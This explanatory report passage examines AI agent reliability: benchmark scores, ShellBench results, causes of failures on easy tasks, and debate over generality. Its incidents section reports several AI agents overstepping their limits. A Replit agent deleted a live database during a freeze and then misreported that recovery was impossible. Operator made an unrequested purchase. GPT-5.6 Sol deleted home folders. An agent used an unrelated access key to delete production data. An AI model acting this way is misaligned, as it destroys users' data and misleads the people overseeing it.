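About three-quarters of the overall rise comes from predictability. Without predictability, the correlation between accuracy and the average of the other two scores is only 0.55. With 15 agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.8.

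Predictability rises with accuracy partly because of how the Brier score works. Imagine an agent that claims 80% confidence after every task, whatever happened. It loses 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, so if $a$ is its accuracy, its predictability is

$$1-0.04a-0.64(1-a)=0.36+0.60a.$$

The best-fitting line through the 15 real agents is almost the same, $0.37+0.59a$. Real agents vary their confidence, some of them usefully, but the match shows that predictability could have risen this much with accuracy even if no agent had become better at recognising its own failures. Much of the 0.92 therefore comes from how predictability is measured.

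The slopes are also hard to interpret. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 points, from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability rises by only 0.16, from 0.69 to 0.85. However, the least accurate agent already scores 0.92 on robustness, so it can gain at most 0.08 there. It is fairer to compare how far each measure moves toward a perfect score. The most accurate agent has 76% fewer failures than the least accurate one, and its reliability score is 52% closer to 1. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures.

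Repeated failure raises the outcome score as much as repeated success, so the least accurate agent scores 0.80, nearly as high as the best agents. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time. An agent that improves from very poor to mediocre can therefore get a lower consistency score.

A stricter measure, pass^2, counts only success: it is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Estimated from each agent's accuracy and outcome score, with an allowance for the small number of runs, it is about 10% for the least accurate agent and 75% for the most accurate, a rise of 65 points. By this measure, reliability has not lagged behind accuracy.

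"Lags behind" is thus a fair description of the scores that Rabanser and colleagues chose, which deliberately set accuracy aside. But it would be misleading to conclude from them that two years of progress have done little for a user who needs a task done correctly twice in a row. The scores are more informative about what accuracy leaves out, such as whether an agent's confidence helps predict its mistakes. They also show again that a general correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is little help in choosing between similarly accurate agents. Among the six most accurate, the correlation drops to 0.34, and the most reliable agent ranks only fourth in accuracy.

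### Everyday requests in folders full of files

In *ShellBench* (November 2026), Koc, Washikar and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that ordinary users give to AI assistants. They grouped more than 10 million real requests by subject and had developers build 100 tasks from the common types, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. A typical request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, some of them outdated, irrelevant or fraudulent.

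The researchers ran twelve models in five harnesses, leaving out one combination of model and harness. Each agent tried each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in total. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement, and there were usually seven or eight.

| Model | Single attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
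| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 47.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% |

In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once. On about a quarter of tasks, it passed some attempts and failed others. If Astra had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only 24% of them three times in a row, which means that many of its failures must recur on the same tasks.

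The two columns rank the twelve models almost identically. Only three of the 66 pairs swap places, and the two models in each of those pairs score within 2.5 points of each other on a single attempt. One of these pairs is Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5.

The harness made little difference on average, but it could make a large difference for a particular model. Astra passed 64.7% of single attempts in OpenAI's Codex and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, a gap of nine points. The gap was 17 points for the share of tasks it passed on all three attempts, 54.7% against 37.7%. Gemini 4 Carbon had nearly equal single-attempt scores in Claude Code (54.1%) and a simpler harness called Pi (54.6%), but it passed all three attempts on 33.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 41.7% in Pi.

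Many failures were omissions. In one task, the user wants a restaurant for a group with different budgets, diets and journeys, and asks the agent to name the files behind its decision on budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152. In 331 runs, their only fault was not naming all the required files. The user had asked for the files, so these agents did fail to follow instructions, but many people would accept the recommendation anyway. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

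Some of the variation between attempts comes from the grading. On 90 of the 100 tasks, the judge was another AI agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test. When the researchers had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received at least one pass and one fail. Because errors compound across requirements, a judge that wrongly failed 1% of the requirements an agent had met would fail 8% of perfect submissions with eight requirements. The true rates of success on all three attempts are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

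Nobody measured how well people do on these tasks, and searching 188 files takes much longer than the few seconds needed for a clearly easy question. The developers also tried the tasks on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, then considered difficulty when choosing which to include. A pass rate of 62.5% therefore doesn't mean Astra fails more than a third of everyday requests.

Of the 26,151 runs that met every requirement for correctness, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply. However, some safety requirements partly measure completeness. Among the 20 tasks chosen for publication, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to make sure that somebody would collect a child from school. Agents failed it in 79.5% of runs, and a plan that didn't mention the child counted as a failure.

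## Failures and performance of AI systems in use

An agent's mistake in a benchmark affects only a copy of a database or an invented customer, but in use the same mistake can affect real accounts, and some such mistakes make the news. Rabanser and colleagues open their paper on agent reliability with three cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a system failed at something that an ordinary employee would have got right.

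### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. The project was under a freeze meant to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

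An employee needs no technical skill to follow an instruction to change nothing. Coding benchmarks mostly score whether the finished software works, so a high score would not have shown Lemkin that an agent might break such an instruction. Testers could have revealed this risk by declaring a freeze on a copy of a database, introducing a fault that invites a repair, and checking afterwards whether the data had changed. They would have needed many runs, because an agent that deletes data once in 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of completing 100 test sessions without a deletion.

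When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, and this agent had also been wrong about the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

### Eggs that nobody ordered

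Earlier that year, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen on the delivery service Instacart without asking him, according to his column, which the NZ Herald republished. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. A human assistant would have told Fowler the price and let him decide whether to buy them.

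According to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, OpenAI had reported that Operator succeeded on 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks. Operator succeeded on only 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, which also covers desktop programs. These scores measure how often an agent completes what it was asked to do, but not how often it also does something it wasn't asked to do.

OpenAI's safety tests came much closer to predicting the purchase. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which Operator, running without safeguards, made 13 errors on 100 everyday prompts. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

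If Operator skips 8% of confirmations, independently of each other, someone who gives it ten such tasks has a 57% chance that at least one will go ahead without confirmation. Most of these omissions would do no harm, because the user wanted the purchase anyway. In Fowler's case, Operator made two errors. It bought something when he had asked only for a search, and it didn't ask him to confirm. The published figures don't include a rate for both errors occurring together, but they did show that Operator would sometimes skip confirmation. Newer agents have drawn similar complaints. *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that Meta's employees had seen the company's Muse agent take actions they had not requested.

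### Illegal advice from a city chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the chatbot told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, although landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases. A city clerk might not know these rules by heart but could look them up.

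The original investigation, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, reports that the chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, they all got the same wrong answer. Someone who checked the advice by asking again would therefore probably have become more confident in the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues instead write that the chatbot gave the ten journalists different wrong answers.

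Other answers did vary when auditors repeated a question or changed its wording slightly. In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the chatbot twice about business waste. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

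A benchmark of general knowledge could not have predicted much of this, because it contains few questions about New York's business rules and tests a model without the city's documents and instructions. City staff could have tested the chatbot itself by asking it a few hundred common questions, each in several wordings, and having lawyers check the answers. When the auditors recommended testing the chatbot for inaccurate and inconsistent answers, the agency responsible replied that it already did so and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether the test had checked for inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

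The agency also claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the agency had left some questions out of the calculation. With every question included, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%, depending on the week.

The auditors and the agency also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, the share of ratings that were negative, while the agency counted negative ratings as a share of all responses and got about 2.25%. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. Annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, but a shopkeeper who wrongly believes that refusing cash is legal has no reason to complain. The city had shut the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, after the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani,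 called it "functionally unusable", as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports.

### Home folders deleted in 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest coding models of its time, achieved the best result so far on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's tests (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). In July 2026, users reported that it had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac (eWeek, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*).

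Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most involved users who had given the agent full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits what a program can change. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A person would normally look inside a folder before permanently deleting it, and would not mistake years of documents for temporary files.

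The Terminal-Bench result did not reveal this problem, but a more specific test did. OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, *GPT-5.6*, states that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A buyer who compared only the benchmark scores would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in unrequested actions.

### Incidents and miles driven

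Calculating a failure rate from a handful of deletions requires knowing the total number of sessions. Five deletions would be a rate of one in 200 if there were 1,000 sessions, but one in two million if there were ten million. News reports don't give this total, and they are more likely to cover failures that are damaging or funny.

Exposure is much better recorded for driverless cars, because their operators know how many miles they have driven. Waymo's cars run on a specialised driving system, not a language model, so their safety record is no evidence about chatbots, but it does show how a good average can coexist with a failure at something people find easy. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).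 Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own roads. But the advantage would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate more than fivefold.

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, a signal that most human drivers understand at once.

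Waymo says that the closure incident caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not have changed the injury figure even if it had happened before June. Rare situations also have little effect on an average. If closures made up one mile in 100,000, the cars would have encountered them on 2,700 of the 270 million miles, and mishandling every one could have hardly changed the overall crash rate. The average is the right figure for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent, but a regulator can't use it to predict whether the cars will stop at the next closure.

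### What programmers produce with AI

Two studies from 2026 measured what programmers produced with AI, which is closer to what employers care about than a test score. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that developers later undid did not rise.

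The unchanged share of reversals is mildly reassuring about the quality of the code. But because the number of changes doubled, so did the number of reversals, and the count omits faults that nobody noticed or that somebody fixed with a further change. Developers told to produce more may also have split their work into smaller pull requests, which are easier to get right. Where colleagues review changes before accepting them, the share reflects the reviewers' work as well as the model's.

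The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At 180%, there was more than twice as much coding activity per release as before.

Unreliable code that needed a lot of correction, slow reviews, or developers saving their work in smaller steps could explain this result. Downloads depend on whether people want the software. Neither study therefore gives a failure rate for a model. To get one, a firm could assign similar jobs at random to developers with and without AI, and count the faults found in each group's code over the following months.

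### Tools, supervision and the choice of tasks

Evidence from AI systems in use reflects both the model and the setup it runs in. A database deletion in April 2026 shows how much the tools matter. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. It used a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, the model that answered the car wash question correctly every time.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), an AI agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

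The harm depended heavily on the hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the key gave access to the whole account. A customer who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command from a program took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, so a customer could now undo the same error by the same model.

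Supervision also affects how many failures go uncaught. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine out of ten failures, only 1% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A model's good record with programmers who check its code is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work unsupervised.

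Users may also give models harder tasks as the models improve. In the invented example below, a new model fails half as often as the old one on both routine and difficult tasks, but its failure rate across all the tasks users give it is more than twice as high.

| | Failures on routine tasks | Failures on difficult tasks | Share of tasks that are difficult | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
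| Old model | 1% | 20% | 5% | 1.95% |
| New model | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 4.3% |

Conversely, users who learn to avoid a model's weak spots may see few failures, although the weaknesses still affect people who don't know about them.

The Princeton researchers recommend an incident-reporting system for AI like the one in aviation, where staff report mishaps in a standard form. Such reports would help developers find the causes of failures and design specific tests for them. To calculate failure rates, researchers would also need companies to publish how many tasks their agents attempted, of what kinds, and with how much supervision.

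## Why models fail at tasks that people find easy

A failure rate measures how often a model goes wrong, but users also need to know the cause to judge whether the next model will do better. Some of the causes researchers have proposed make a model miss the same question every time, and others make its answers vary between attempts.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each with a number. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry". That must be a slip, because together they contain an extra r; "st", "raw" and "berry" would fit. The model gets three numbers that don't show any letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, and must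 add these counts. It will get the well-known wrong answer, two, if it counts the double r in "berry" as one or misses the r in "raw".

The way a tokenizer splits words seems to explain only part of the trouble models have with letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time. Across the models, correctness had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05) and a clearer negative correlation with how often the letter occurred (−0.31). *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) also found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once, and concluded that the main difficulty is the counting. In *CharBench*, tokens mattered more when a model had to locate a letter. GPT-4o found the first occurrence only 65%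 of the time, and models tended to do worse when the letter was inside a long token.

Every model in these comparisons used tokens, so the results can't show whether a model that received single letters would count better. In 2024, ChatGPT got "strawberry" right when asked to spell the word first, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). But spelling a word out both separates its letters and breaks the count into small steps, and either could explain the improvement.

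The form of the input can affect how well models count, even when they don't have to identify letters within a word. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model could count up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Reasoning before answering did not generally help. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median improvement was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

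Developers may also have fixed the famous example without fixing the underlying weakness. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, leading models answered correctly when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", but a misspelling with an extra r and a distracting remark in brackets still misled Gemini. The paper suggests that developers had trained the models on the original question. Its examples come from a few deliberate attempts to mislead the models, so they don't show how common such errors were.

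### Common tasks and common answers

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected models to do better on tasks that are common in such text, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer.

One clear example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and with a shift of 2, "ecv". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode two of these shifts could decode all three. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on the other 22. Those three shifts are well known, because writers often use 1 to explain ciphers,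 Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13.

GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers does not exactly match how often each shift appears in web text. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, may have had a different mix of documents.

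An experiment on sorting helps rule out the explanation that the rare tasks are simply harder. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. It mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so its trouble with reverse alphabetical order did not come from sorting backwards.

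The probability of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ciphers when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, which appears much more often in text. To see how this can happen, suppose the letters in a cipher favour the right word over a wrong one by ten to one, but the wrong word is fifty times as common. A model that combines both kinds of evidence will give the wrong word five times the probability of the right one. The same bias towards familiar answers could explain why models gave the original solutions to famous puzzles that researchers had altered to make them trivial.

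Reasoning models do better on some of these tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1-preview still did better on common tasks than on rare ones when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it sorted them more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded between 47% and 92% of ciphers, depending on how probable the message was.

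These results are two years old, and current models probably do better on the same tests. The results suggest that reasoning lets a model do many rare tasks correctly but leaves it somewhat biased toward common ones, and that this bias appears only when the task is hard enough to cause errors.

### A model that solves only hard puzzles

Researchers usually can't check how often a task appeared in a chatbot's training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on data he made himself. The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

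An ordinary algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. The model, a GPT (the same type of network as ChatGPT), learned only to predict the next symbol.

The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them, it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It solved two others by a different route and failed on the remaining two. It can't have memorised its answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

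When Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so running it again or checking its confidence would rarely have helped.

The training boards explain this. A random board is almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million can be solved within 20 moves. A set of a million random boards therefore has about a 72% chance of containing none that easy.

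The model practiced the last move, since every training solution passes through a board that is one move from finished. But that board came after a long series of moves, and almost certainly never as the starting board. The model could finish the puzzle from such a board only when its own earlier moves had led there.

Bhatia's experiment shows that uneven training data can produce a model that does hard tasks and fails trivial ones. Chatbots learn from far more varied data, including many easy questions, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular chatbot fails for this reason. Some elementary tasks may still be rare in chatbots' training data, because people seldom write down what everyone can see, such as how many mugs on a table have no steam above them.

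### Details that reach the model but not the answer

A model that handles pictures has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. The encoder may fail to record a detail, or the language model may fail to use it. To tell which happened, researchers train a probe, a small program that tries to read the detail from the encoder's numbers.

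*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on grids of coloured squares. The model gets a number for each colour, such as 0 for white and 1 for red, and must copy out the grid as numbers. People would find a large grid tedious, but each square is easy. The table shows how many three-colour grids the models copied without a mistake.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
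|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97.3% | 94.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 97.3% | 69.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Occasional slips can't explain how suddenly the scores fall. GPT-5-mini got 99.9% of individual squares right on the 6 × 6 grids but only 66% on the 9 × 9 grids. If its accuracy on individual squares had stayed at 99.9%, it would have copied 92% of the 9 × 9 grids perfectly.

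The researchers could not look inside these commercial models, so they trained probes on the image encoders of two models with published weights, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On 12 × 12 grids, both complete models got about 35% of squares right, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing among three colours. The probes got every square right, even on 32 × 32 grids. The encoders had therefore recorded the colours, but the complete models did not use them.

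A further test supports this. Increasing the number of colours from three to ten made the probes less accurate on very dense grids, but it raised Qwen's accuracy on 6 × 6 grids from 70% to 82%. If the encoder had been the problem, more colours should have made the complete model worse. The researchers suggest that more varied squares help a model keep its place as it copies.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes over the complete models. Each probe learned from 8,000 grids with known answers, while the models had no practice and had to answer without reasoning first. The probes also read the codes before a step that compresses them, so some detail may be lost in that step rather than in the language model. Encoders have limits too. On 64 × 64 grids, the probes got only 69% and 55% of squares right.

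Other experiments have had similar results. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that probes could read the positions of objects in charts perfectly from the encoders, but less well from the language models. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question asked about. On 83 such questions, probes on six models' encoders could tell blurred from clear pictures 72% to 79% of the time, but the models changed their answers in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang's evidence is weaker, because the 83 questions were chosen for how little blurring affected one of the models, and because a probe that detects a blur may not be able to identify what was blurred.

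A model may also answer from memory. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), researchers altered well-known optical illusions so that the right answer changed, but many models still gave the old one. Zhang and colleagues proposed that models fail on ActiveVision because they don't look at the image again, which would be another way of not using details that the encoder has recorded.

### Different answers to the same question

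For each new token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If an answer depends on one token and the right token has a probability of 90%, the chance that four attempts all succeed is about 66%.

A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. That raises the success rate on this question from 90% to 100%. But on a question where the right token has a probability of 40% and a wrong one has 60%, the success rate falls from 40% to zero. Temperature zero therefore makes the model either always right or always wrong on a given question.

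Even at temperature zero, online services can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

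Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the software divides up the sums. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The lab rejects a common explanation, that many processors work at once and finish unpredictably, because a graphics chip gave identical results when it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times.

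The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the differences hardly affected probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the lab's own test, reported in *The Unseen Variable*, a large Qwen model gave 80 different responses to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. After the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The 80 versions may have been equally correct, so these results don't give an error rate.

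Other software has adopted the fix, but it slows models down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The type and number of chips can also change a reasoning model's answers and accuracy, according to research summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

### What training rewards

Many models get further training after learning from text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

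Reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k when k is large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt but worse with many. The trained models mostly used solutions that the original models could already produce, so the training had made some of these solutions more frequent and others rarer.

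*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The report calls this result decisive, but the pass@64 figures could mean 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, a difference of one problem.

The loss may depend on which problems developers train the model on. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had never solved, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

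For reliability, this kind of training has both good and bad effects. The invented example below has one familiar and one unusual question.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, one attempt | 60% | 90% |
| Familiar question, all four attempts | 13% | 66% |
| Unusual question, one attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Unusual question, at least one of 64 attempts | 96% | 0% |

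Average accuracy rises from 32.5% to 45%, and the model becomes much more consistent on the familiar question. But it now always fails the unusual one, so a user can no longer get the right answer by trying again. This kind of training would tend to concentrate errors in a few types of question, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were on Humanity's First Exam. Gaps in the training data could produce the same pattern, so the exam results don't show which one caused it.

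The rewards also cover only what the program checks. If each problem appears in only one wording, a model earns no reward for answering a reworded version correctly. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* proposes training models to reverse their answers when a change to the picture reverses the correct answer, which would reward consistency directly.

### Which failures should shrink

Failures to use visual details should become rarer as language models improve. On 12 × 12 grids, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on individual squares rose from 35% to 62% with a larger language model and an encoder of the same size. But InternVL3.5 scored lower with 38 billion parameters (40%) than with 14 billion (46%), even though the larger version has a much bigger encoder. Longer reasoning may help less than a better model, since it brought only a small gain on the visual questions of Humanity's First Exam.

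Random variation should also shrink as models improve, even if nobody fixes the rounding. A model that is better at a task should more often give the right token a probability close to 1, and sampling and batching are then unlikely to change the answer.

Failures caused by rare tasks are more likely to persist. Bhatia's model already solved 99.9% of random boards, and even a perfect score would not have shown whether it could solve the easiest boards. Adding easy boards to the training data should fix that failure, but developers can only do this for gaps they know about. A model that works out rules and applies them to unfamiliar cases would need fewer such fixes. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on rare tasks is evidence that models can gain some of this ability through general progress.

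Models may keep struggling with letters and long counts as long as they read tokens and keep track of their work in text, but they can avoid these problems by using tools. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models had to track how something changed over many steps, such as a series of rearrangements. Their accuracy levelled off at 17% to 45% when they reasoned in writing, but reached 77% to 95% when they handed the work to tools.

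If developers keep rewarding single correct answers to problems that models can already solve, average scores may rise while the remaining failures become more entrenched. Rewarding correct answers across several wordings of the same problem, and including problems that a model has never solved, should make those failures rarer.

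## The dispute over what these failures say about generality

The best models solve research problems in mathematics and still get some elementary questions wrong. Few researchers deny either fact, but they disagree about what follows. Some see the mistakes as remaining flaws that will soon disappear, and some think developers have neglected reliability and should train for it. Others infer that the models lack understanding, and a fourth group thinks the importance of the mistakes depends mostly on how people use a model. The disagreement is largely about how far a benchmark score supports broader claims about a model.

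### From a score to a claim about ability

Psychologists faced this problem when they began to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is said to measure. For example, scores on an arithmetic test should correlate strongly with scores on other arithmetic tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two properties to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

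In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

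These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, the experts would have had to misjudge a great many papers for the overall pattern to be wrong.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how claims about a benchmark can go beyond what it tests. They consider it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but its creators also presented it as a probe of "informal reasoning ability", which needs further argument. They also give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

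If success on competition problems is weak evidence that a model has a general ability to reason, then miscounting a row of mugs is also weak evidence that it lacks one.

### General ability with shrinking exceptions

If one general ability underlies most benchmark scores, models that improve on hard tests should also make fewer elementary mistakes. Epoch AI took a similar view of common-sense failures in its May 2026 newsletter, comparing them to human cognitive biases, in which people get a question wrong because they don't think about it carefully. The newsletter's author found such failures increasingly hard to find and expected them to matter little in practice, because a model that made a mistake during a longer task would probably catch it.

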